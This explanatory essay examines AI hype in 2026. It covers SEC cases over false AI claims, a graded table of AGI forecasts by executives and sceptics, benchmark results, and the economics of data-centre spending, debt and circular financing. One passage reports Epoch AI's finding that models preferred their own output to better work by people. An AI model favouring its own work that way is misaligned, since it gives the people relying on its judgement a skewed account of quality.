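The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first two cases over misleading claims about AI in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, had said that it used machine learning on its clients' spending and social media data to choose investments, but it had never built that system. It paid a $225,000 penalty. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, a claim it could not back up, and paid $175,000. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

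In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice software to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by saying the software removed the need for people to take orders. In fact, people had to help with the great majority of orders. The SEC imposed no penalty, partly because of Presto's financial condition.

Private start-ups have faced more serious accusations. In June 2024 the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment company that claimed to use AI, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million, in part by lying about its customers. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by saying that the app used AI to complete purchases on any website. According to prosecutors, the app completed effectively no purchases automatically, and workers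 in the Philippines entered the orders by hand.

All of these cases concern claims that were already true or false when the company made them. Investigators could count how many of Nate's purchases a machine had completed and compare the answer with what Saniger told investors. No similar check in 2026 could show whether AGI will arrive in 2029, so investigators would need evidence that the speaker did not believe the forecast or had hidden facts that undermined it. A sincere enthusiast leaves no such evidence, so the lack of cases about AGI doesn't show that the forecasts are sound.

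Fines of this size would not deter a large lab. Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000, while the hypothetical AI company discussed earlier gained about $30 billion in value from a single announcement that investors barely believed. A shareholder lawsuit would threaten such a company much more.

A company can raise its share price by announcing a change of plan, without saying anything false about a product. In April 2026 the struggling shoe company Allbirds announced that it was moving into AI, and its market value rose from $21 million to $148 million in a day. People often call this AI washing, and the announcement closely resembles the dot-com name changes that Cooper and colleagues studied. But Allbirds later sold its shoe business and renamed itself Smartbird. Investors who paid seven times the previous day's price may have been foolish, but if the company meant to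 do what it announced, they would struggle to show that they were deceived.

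## How accurate have predictions of near AGI been?

Company leaders have usually been too early in predicting when AI would take over people's work, but progress in mathematics has beaten at least one of OpenAI's forecasts. The best-known sceptics have tended to underestimate the technology, and the crash that some of them expected had not come by early December 2026.

Many of the forecasts in the table below are listed in *2025 in AI predictions*, by the blogger jessicata, who collects dated forecasts every year and grades the ones that have come due. Fortune (2026) reported the two that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made at Davos in January 2026. The table leaves out claims without a date, because nobody can mark them wrong. For example, Sam Altman said that AI might do 30 to 40 per cent of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future", according to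 Fortune (2025).

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | An impressive "proto-AGI" that has learned basic vision, sound, movement and language | End of 2019 | Roughly three years late |
| Legg, 2011 | 50 per cent chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |
| Huang, March 2024 | AGI, if that means passing human tests | 2029 | Open, but looks likely |
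| Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Did not happen |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI matches the intellectual abilities of Nobel prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "probably" arrives during this president's term | January 2029 | Open |
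| Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything, "for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met, with under four weeks left |
| Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI has an intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI can make "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Exceeded |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | 50 per cent chance of AGI | About 2030 | Open |
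| Amodei, January 2026 | AI replaces the work of all software developers | January 2027 | Not met, with weeks left |

A forecast can be wrong without being exaggerated. Someone who says "probably" and means 70 per cent should be wrong three times in ten. Elon Musk's record is harder to excuse, because he went from "probably" to "for sure" while extending his deadline by a year, before the first deadline had passed.

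Shane Legg's record is the best evidence that a lab founder can predict early AGI for reasons other than money. In October 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind, he ended a talk to 50 people in London with a slide about what AI might be like in the early 2020s. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes the slide as the climax of the afternoon. In 2011 he put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. DeepMind was a small start-up by then, so he had something to gain, but Google did not buy it until 2014, and he has still kept 2028 as his 50 per cent date. The "proto-AGI" he predicted came late. The nearest match is probably Gato, a single DeepMind network from 2022 that could caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

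### Definitions that moved

Legg's date has stayed the same, but what he expects by then may have changed. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he now sees a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 an artificial agent will be able to handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. "Full" AGI, which could also invent scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later. In 2011 he spoke only of "human level", a term he called rather vague. He may have lowered his standard since then or just defined the same one more clearly.

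Jensen Huang's definitions have moved much further. At Stanford in March 2024, he said that the timing of AGI depended on its definition, and that AI could pass human tests within five years (Nellis, 2024). SIEPR, which hosted the event, quotes him as saying "you need to know what the definition of success is". Two years later, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion within five to 20 years. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable for ever. Fortune (2026) noted that few AI researchers accept this definition. On the August 2026 earnings call, he said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot, although AGI is supposed to be general. His 2024 forecast about tests may well turn out right, but it does not support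 his later claims that AGI has arrived.

OpenAI's research intern is a more serious case, because the company named a date in advance. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman's statement from October 2025, in which he also called it plausible that OpenAI would have "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026) reported that Altman repeated the claim on stage later that month.

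OpenAI's claim is believable. By mid-August its agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every day its human researchers worked. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, but human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim. However, OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged the result itself. Outsiders would learn more from the 2028 goal if OpenAI said now what would count as failure.

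Greg Brockman was more cautious about AGI than "Welcome to the AGI era" suggests. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel" that its era had begun. GPT-6 Astra had all but completed the ARC-AGI-3 test, but researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that the test measures how well a system adapts to new problems and leaves out many other parts of intelligence. He doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI.

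### Amodei and the 90 per cent

In March 2025 Amodei said that in three to six months AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant, and he added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

In autumn 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, checked the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, generously interpreting it as a claim about Anthropic's own code. Redwood estimated that AI had written about half of the lines Anthropic added to its shared code. On a few teams the share was about 90 per cent.

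The prediction did not come true on time. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson put the share of code written by AI across the company at 70 to 90 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at more than 80 per cent of merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders estimate 90 per cent or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. So after fourteen months, Anthropic had met the prediction on that broader count but had not clearly met it for merged code alone.

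Other companies were further behind. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* puts the AI-written share of Google's new code at 50 per cent in autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026. DX, which measures programmers' productivity, surveyed developers at more than 500 organisations and found an average of about 30 per cent for early 2026. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the prediction, and its answer began with an F. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged the prediction a failure for the industry as a whole.

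Redwood Research reads "three to six months" as implying about a 65 per cent chance within six months. If so, an honest, well-calibrated forecaster would miss about one time in three, so the miss is weak evidence that Amodei exaggerated. His later statements are better evidence. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff pressed him, he changed this to "on many teams", but many journalists reported the first version. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look fast, and worries more about his reluctance to admit a miss than about the bold forecast. It also praises him for making a checkable prediction.

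The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the share of work it does. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90 per cent of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. In March 2026 the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff estimated a fourfold gain in output, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. An investor who took "90 per cent of the code" to mean a company without programmers would have been badly misled.

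### What AI can do in December 2026

AI has improved fastest at problems whose answers can be checked. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the only problem that no AI had yet managed, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability.

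AI has also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved with AI. The same month a start-up's research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run (*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, The Quantum Insider, 2026). OpenAI had expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, so its forecast was too cautious by about two years. Aidan McLau, another forecaster on jessicata's list, gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. He was wrong, but the Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and it was proved less than a year after his deadline.

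AI does much worse when it has to do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

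Epoch's result is evidence against the claim that AI can now replace experts, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. It doesn't show that AI falls short of ordinary office workers, because Epoch hires skilled researchers and most people would fail its standard too.

One likely reason for the difference is that a computer can check a proof at little cost. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 50 attempts have a 99.5 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof. If the same model writes market reports and gets one in ten right, 50 attempts will produce about five good reports and 45 bad ones, and a person has to be paid to tell them apart.

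The proofs support executives who said that AI was improving very quickly, and they make "it's all marketing" a poor description of the technology. Epoch's tests count against executives who say that AGI is already here, at least if customers take that to mean a system that can do a professional's job unsupervised. Hassabis's test for AGI is whether an AI can come up with a new conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis, not just prove the existing one. In 2025 he thought this was probably three to five years away.

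### The sceptics' record

Sceptics make technical predictions about what AI will be able to do and financial predictions about how investments in it will perform. One kind can be right while the other is wrong, since a company with excellent technology can still lose its investors' money.

| Who and when | Prediction | Kind | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, August 2024 | The AI bubble's collapse may be imminent | Financial | Did not happen |
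| Marcus, 2025 | No single system does more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025 | Technical | Right |
| Storm, October 2025 | Language models have peaked, and bigger ones will bring AGI no closer | Technical | Wrong about the peak |
| Storm, October 2025 | The bubble is "about to burst" | Financial | Had not happened after 14 months |
| Chollet, 2025 | The bubble bursts in 2026, perhaps | Financial | Not met, with weeks left |

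Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked in his newsletter in August 2023 whether generative AI might turn out to be a dud. His best prediction was narrower and concerned a list of hard tasks he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. One task was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. In an online post, jessicata judged that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks by the end of 2025, though a commenter thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably manage the programming task as well. Marcus was right about 2025, while many enthusiasts were too optimistic. One had predicted that AI would score 75 per cent on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best score was 37.2 per cent.

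The economist Servaas Storm based his case in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* on real findings. GPT-5 had disappointed its users. Language models could predict where a planet would move next but failed to discover Newton's law of gravity. In a METR trial, programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools from early 2025. His mistake was to treat the limits of those models as lasting. The technology had not peaked, and less than a year later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it credited to years of research as well as heavy investment in training. Storm may still be right that size alone would not have been enough.

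Storm also quoted an S&P Global forecast, which he called upbeat, that generative AI would bring in $85 billion of revenue in 2029. By July 2026, Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $65 billion a year. Costs have risen too, so his financial prediction may yet come true, but part of his evidence for it was far too pessimistic.

In Mind Matters' *AI and the extraordinary claims made without extraordinary evidence*, Jeffrey Funk, who believes there is a bubble, acknowledged in June 2026 that the Nasdaq share index had risen 20 per cent since an estimate the previous October put the bubble's size at $35 trillion. The sceptics have been wrong about the timing so far, but the gain does not prove them wrong about what AI shares are worth, because prices also rise in a bubble before it bursts. A prediction that the crash will come some day cannot be refuted, and the same is true of executives'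 predictions of AGI when they give no date.

### Forecasters with less at stake

Company leaders seem to give earlier dates than most independent forecasters, though the size of the gap depends on which forecasters they are compared with. In 2025 Amodei thought AI would quite likely be better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2027 or 2028. Altman expected AGI by January 2029. The researcher Nikola Jurkovic's middle estimate for AI that beats people at more than 95 per cent of intellectual work was the end of 2029. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz chose 2031 for a typical definition of AGI. Redwood Research's post predicted that AI would fully automate research engineering at the leading company around the start of 2032, which is only part of what AGI would have to do.

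The gap between these leaders' forecasts and those of people who follow AI closely is therefore roughly two to four years. Some outsiders expect AGI as early as the executives do. The researcher Andrew Critch, for example, put a 75 per cent chance on AGI by the end of 2028. Hassabis, who runs a frontier lab, expects it about as late as Jurkovic does.

This gap is not large compared with how much careful forecasters revise their estimates. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published a scenario, *AI 2027*. Its rough middle estimate for an AI that could do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply, was 2028. Later that year Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, ran its model with his own middle estimates and got May 2031 for a similar milestone. The group sells no AI, but admitting a delay was somewhat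 embarrassing because its best-known work has a date in the title. The Metaculus forecasters in Andrews and Farboodi's study also sometimes moved their date for general AI later. Redwood Research doubted that Anthropic would admit a miss as quickly if powerful AI did not arrive by early 2027.

The gap with AI researchers in general is much wider. Those whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, about twenty years after Amodei's date. The difference is partly because "every task" is a harder test than "almost all", and partly because the survey is older. In 2025, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of working hours in the United States by 2030, up from 2 per cent. Amodei told the Davos audience that half of all white-collar jobs would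 disappear within five years. These forecasts are very different, because AI could assist with a fifth of working hours without eliminating any jobs.

Independent forecasters have also sometimes underestimated the pace of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected the length of the tasks that AI can complete to double about every 170 days, or to grow about 4.4 times a year. METR measures this length as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time. It instead grew eightfold in a year, from about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and by this measure he was right, though most jobs require success more than half the time.

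### Why the people in charge are optimists

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, attributes the companies' claims to their spending. The companies have made big investments "and they have to pay off", he says in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, suggests that researchers who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to take jobs at companies investing heavily in them, which could explain the claims without anyone exaggerating.

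Investors sort people in the same way, and the effect can be large. In a hypothetical group of 100 would-be founders, honest estimates for AGI average 2036, with a standard deviation of four years. If investors back the ten with the earliest dates, those ten will expect AGI in about 2029 on average. If the whole group's average is right, the funded founders' predictions will be about seven years too early on average, even though all of them are sincere.

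Legg's steady forecast shows that he believed in a 2028 date for AGI before there was much money in saying so, but it doesn't rule out a selection effect. Someone who expected AGI in 2080 would have had less reason to start DeepMind in 2010, and the public would probably never have heard that person's forecast.

On the other hand, investors may have backed the people who run AI labs partly because their earlier predictions were right. Most AI researchers in 2015 did not expect machines to hold a conversation or write software within ten years. The people who bet on large neural networks predicted this progress better than their colleagues, and some of them now run the labs. Simply adding seven years to their forecasts would ignore that record.

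Just as people who believe AGI is near tend to join AI companies, doubters tend to stay in universities, so surveys of academics may give dates that are too late. jessicata's list is also biased, because people who expect something striking next year are more likely to publish a prediction about it. A better comparison would ask researchers finishing their doctorates when they expect AGI, before they choose between a university and a company, and repeat the question every year. If those who joined the labs gave earlier dates from the start, self-selection would explain the gap. If their dates moved earlier only after they received shares, financial interest would be a more likely explanation, although by then they would also have seen unreleased models.

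## Has AI spending outrun what it can earn?

AI does not yet earn enough to pay for the data centres that companies are building for it. That doesn't prove there is a bubble, because anyone who builds a data centre has to spend before earning, and AI revenue has grown very fast. But customers will have to pay several times what they pay now to cover the cost, and the builders can't wait long for the money, because chips go out of date within a few years.

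### Spending and revenue in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For all of 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. The total is about $730 billion, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

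These companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

The companies mostly defend the spending by pointing to customers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could bring in $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence, and he found no mentions by Amazon or Alphabet for the quarter. These two companies are the biggest spenders, and they did not use AGI to justify the data centres to shareholders, though their directors may still believe in it.

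OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion in the third quarter (The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). OpenAI's own adjusted figure for its operating loss was $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. That figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which brings the loss to $13.5 billion (金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026).

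Then OpenAI's growth stalled. At the end of November, its run-rate revenue was about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier and about 20 per cent below what the company had expected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and companies can use some judgement in calculating it. Four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion. Growth during the quarter could explain some of the gap, but OpenAI also adds a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. In October, the company gave a run-rate $20 billion lower than the figure it had given investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is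 Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

OpenAI's plans depend on much more growth. In a July presentation it forecast revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, so revenue would have to grow about 77 per cent a year. Over the same period it expected to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure, and to use up $278 billion more cash than it brought in (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Partners would finance much of the building. OpenAI has about $130 billion in hand and expects to use up $45 billion this year, so its money would last almost three years at that rate.

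Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and its operating loss was $693 million. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, but quarterly revenue growth slowed from roughly 150 per cent in the second quarter to 46 per cent in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

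| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth since the second quarter | Nearly 50% | 46% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5bn | $0.6bn |
| Future computing | $856bn planned, 2026–2030 | $895bn committed |

### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. But $72.4 billion of it came from an accounting rule, as Nolan explained when the S-1 appeared. Anthropic had raised money by issuing convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

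Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 1 per cent of its shares. If the company's value later rises to $900 billion, the note is worth $9 billion. The company records the extra $8 billion as a loss because what it owes the investor is now worth more, even though it has paid out no money. This loss grows as the company's value rises.

The other shareholders bear a real cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company, but Anthropic never has to pay $72.4 billion in cash. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in those six months, and Mowshowitz calls the company profitable on that basis.

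### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's commitments are a better reason to worry than its net loss. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) added up seven computing contracts and got $630 billion. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion, and Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November gave $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments outside that total.

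Tully calculates that 70 per cent of the $630 billion is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay $441 billion whether or not it uses the computers. Much of that will go to the three largest cloud companies. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less, and many of them can leave at short notice. As of June, they had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion in future payments, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

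A price war would therefore hurt Anthropic quickly, and the company has warned investors that it might have to cut prices. In the second quarter it collected $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. At half the price and with the same usage, it would have collected $5.8 billion, leaving almost nothing for staff. The damage might be smaller in practice, because cheaper models usually attract more use. Anthropic also has large reserves to cover losses. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale raised another $81 billion.

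### How much must one year's spending earn?

The answer depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have a useful life of six years. If better chips make the old ones uneconomic sooner, the real figure may be closer to three years.

The calculation below estimates the yearly revenue that would cover the $730 billion that the four companies are spending in 2026. Alphabet put about 65 per cent of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking, and the rest into data centres. If all four companies do the same, they are spending about $475 billion on chips and related equipment and $255 billion on buildings. The calculation assumes that the buildings last 20 years, that electricity and staff cost $30 billion a year, and that investors want a return of 10 per cent. The company recovers its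 investment in equal yearly payments, as a bank does with a mortgage:

yearly payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the annual return and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. At a 10 per cent return, each dollar spent on chips must bring back about 23 cents a year if the chips last six years, or about 40 cents a year if they last three.

| Revenue needed each year ($bn) | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
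|---|---|---|
| To pay for chips | 109 | 191 |
| To pay for buildings | 30 | 30 |
| To run the data centres | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 169 | 251 |

This is what the owners of the data centres need, but an AI lab that rents them has to charge its customers more because it also pays staff and trains new models. In the second quarter, Anthropic collected $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing. If every lab collected revenue at that ratio and the labs used all of the new capacity, customers would have to pay about $350 billion a year if chips lasted six years, or about $520 billion if they lasted three.

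OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. That would have to grow to between three and five times as much to reach the required $350 billion to $520 billion. At 50 per cent growth a year, reaching the lower figure would take about three years and the higher one almost four. After three years, chips that last six years would have half their lives left, but those that last three would need replacing.

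The comparison is too harsh in one way, because the four companies use the data centres to improve their own search, advertising and office products and to sell ordinary cloud services, as well as to serve AI labs. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48 per cent.

But the calculation covers only one year of building. If the companies spent $730 billion every year and the chips lasted six years, the data centres would have to earn about $1 trillion a year by the sixth year.

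### What customers gain

In *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from February 2026, Yotzov and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of firms reported no effect from AI on their employment or productivity. The firms' executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent later. Since output would rise less than productivity, they apparently also expected to employ slightly fewer people.

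If American output rose by 0.8 per cent, the country would produce about $260 billion more each year. Customers won't pay all of that to AI companies. If they paid a third, AI companies would get less than $90 billion a year from the United States, well short of what the data centres need. So if the executives are right, the builders have probably spent too much. But the executives may well be wrong, since those who have seen no effect from AI have little to base a forecast on.

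The survey also came before most of the growth of 2026. The number of businesses paying Anthropic at a rate of more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900, according to Tully. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. These customers can stop at any time, so their rising bills are better evidence of value than yearly subscriptions, which may go unused. Still, some may be experimenting, and managers who have told staff to use AI may not yet have checked what it saves.

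Both findings can be true. If one firm in ten gets a large benefit and spends heavily, AI revenue can grow quickly while the other nine see no benefit. Whether the data centres pay off then depends on how many of the remaining firms also come to benefit and spend more.

The shortage of computing power is weaker evidence of value than it seems, because labs use much of the capacity to develop future models. By October the price of capacity was rising, and Evan Conrad, who runs the computing marketplace San Francisco Compute, described "a big gold rush". Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term computing is also consistent with a shortage. But according to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of the year to serve its customers, and far more on computing for research. So part of the demand comes from labs that expect to earn the money later, and that demand could disappear if their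 investors lost confidence.

More efficient software could also leave data centres with spare capacity. Meta told investors that its AI model, Muse, takes a lot of computing to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year. That would help Meta make a profit. But if every lab did the same, people would have to use AI ten times as much to keep the same number of chips busy.

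### Money that goes in a circle

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier funds the customers who buy its products. The best-known example began in September 2025, when Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would build data centres with Nvidia's chips. The following steps show how $10 billion of such an investment could work, assuming that the chips cost Nvidia $3 billion to make:

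1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for new shares.
2. OpenAI spends the $10 billion on Nvidia's chips, either directly or by renting them from a company that buys them.
3. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit.
4. Investors see the higher profit and pay more for Nvidia's shares.

Nvidia has in effect swapped chips that cost it $3 billion for OpenAI shares priced at $10 billion. Nobody outside the two companies has paid anything yet. If OpenAI's customers eventually pay enough, the shares will be worth that price. If they don't, Nvidia's OpenAI shares will lose much of their value, and Nvidia will lose one of its largest buyers at the same time.

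A customer can also get a stake in its supplier. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips from AMD, a rival of Nvidia, in a deal that could make OpenAI one of AMD's largest shareholders. AMD was in effect giving OpenAI a discount in the form of shares.

Anthropic has similar ties, since some of the companies it pays for computing are also among its shareholders and lenders (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Google can count on at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic, but only if Anthropic stays in business.

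These deals are not fraudulent, and they produce usable data centres. A chip maker may also know better than most investors which of its customers are likely to succeed. But investors may count the same dollar several times as a sign of demand. They can avoid this by counting only money from customers not involved in the deals. By that measure Anthropic does well, because businesses paid it $13.1 billion in six months to use its models. OpenAI does worse, because it relies on outside funding to cover a loss larger than its revenue.

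### Debt, and who would lose

When a company funds a project from its own profits, its shareholders bear the loss if the project fails, while borrowing spreads the loss to other people. Hyperscalers had long been savers, but in 2026 they began selling long-term bonds on a large scale, including a 100-year bond from Alphabet. Morgan Stanley estimated that the world would spend about $3 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028, with about half coming from sources such as private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies outside the rules that apply to banks.

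Some of the commitments don't appear as debt. Meta, for example, is putting up 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Others must supply the remaining $33 billion or so, which Meta doesn't owe, but it will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. In August the Wall Street Journal put the large technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments at $3 trillion. Alphabet alone has agreed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that have not started. The total is more than five times its capital spending this year, though Alphabet will pay it over many years.

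Suppose a developer builds a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion from shareholders and an $8 billion loan from a private credit fund. The tenant then fails, and the building and its chips sell for $5 billion. The shareholders lose their $2 billion, and the fund gets back $5 billion. If the fund had borrowed part of the $8 billion from a bank, the bank might lose money too. Many of the fund's investors could be pension schemes and insurance companies, whose savers may not know their money is invested in the data centre.

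Oracle shows how this could start. It has borrowed at least $100 billion to build data centres for Stargate, its venture with OpenAI and SoftBank. In September 2026 it tried to delay payments by sending the developer of a New Mexico data centre a force majeure notice, a claim that events beyond its control excused it from its obligations. Blue Owl Capital, a private credit lender, owns the developer. On 8 October the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record 2.61 per cent a year.

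If the premium of 2.61 per cent covered only expected losses, and lenders expected to recover 40 per cent of their money after a default, Oracle's chance of default would be about 4.4 per cent a year, or about 20 per cent over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers also charge for taking the risk. Even so, lenders were much more worried about Oracle than about its richer rivals.

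Ordinary shareholders would probably lose the most money in a crash. In late 2025 the five largest technology companies made up about 30 per cent of the S&P 500, so anyone with an American index fund had a large stake in AI. The damage could also spread beyond investors. An economist at HSBC said in November that very little could prevent a global recession if the AI boom collapsed.

### The falls of 2026

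Part of the AI boom has already ended in a crash. In late June and July, South Korea's KOSPI share index fell 44 per cent in 40 days, wiping out $2.18 trillion in market value. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI, accounted for more than half of the index. Investors feared that technology companies were earning too little from their data centres and would soon buy fewer chips.

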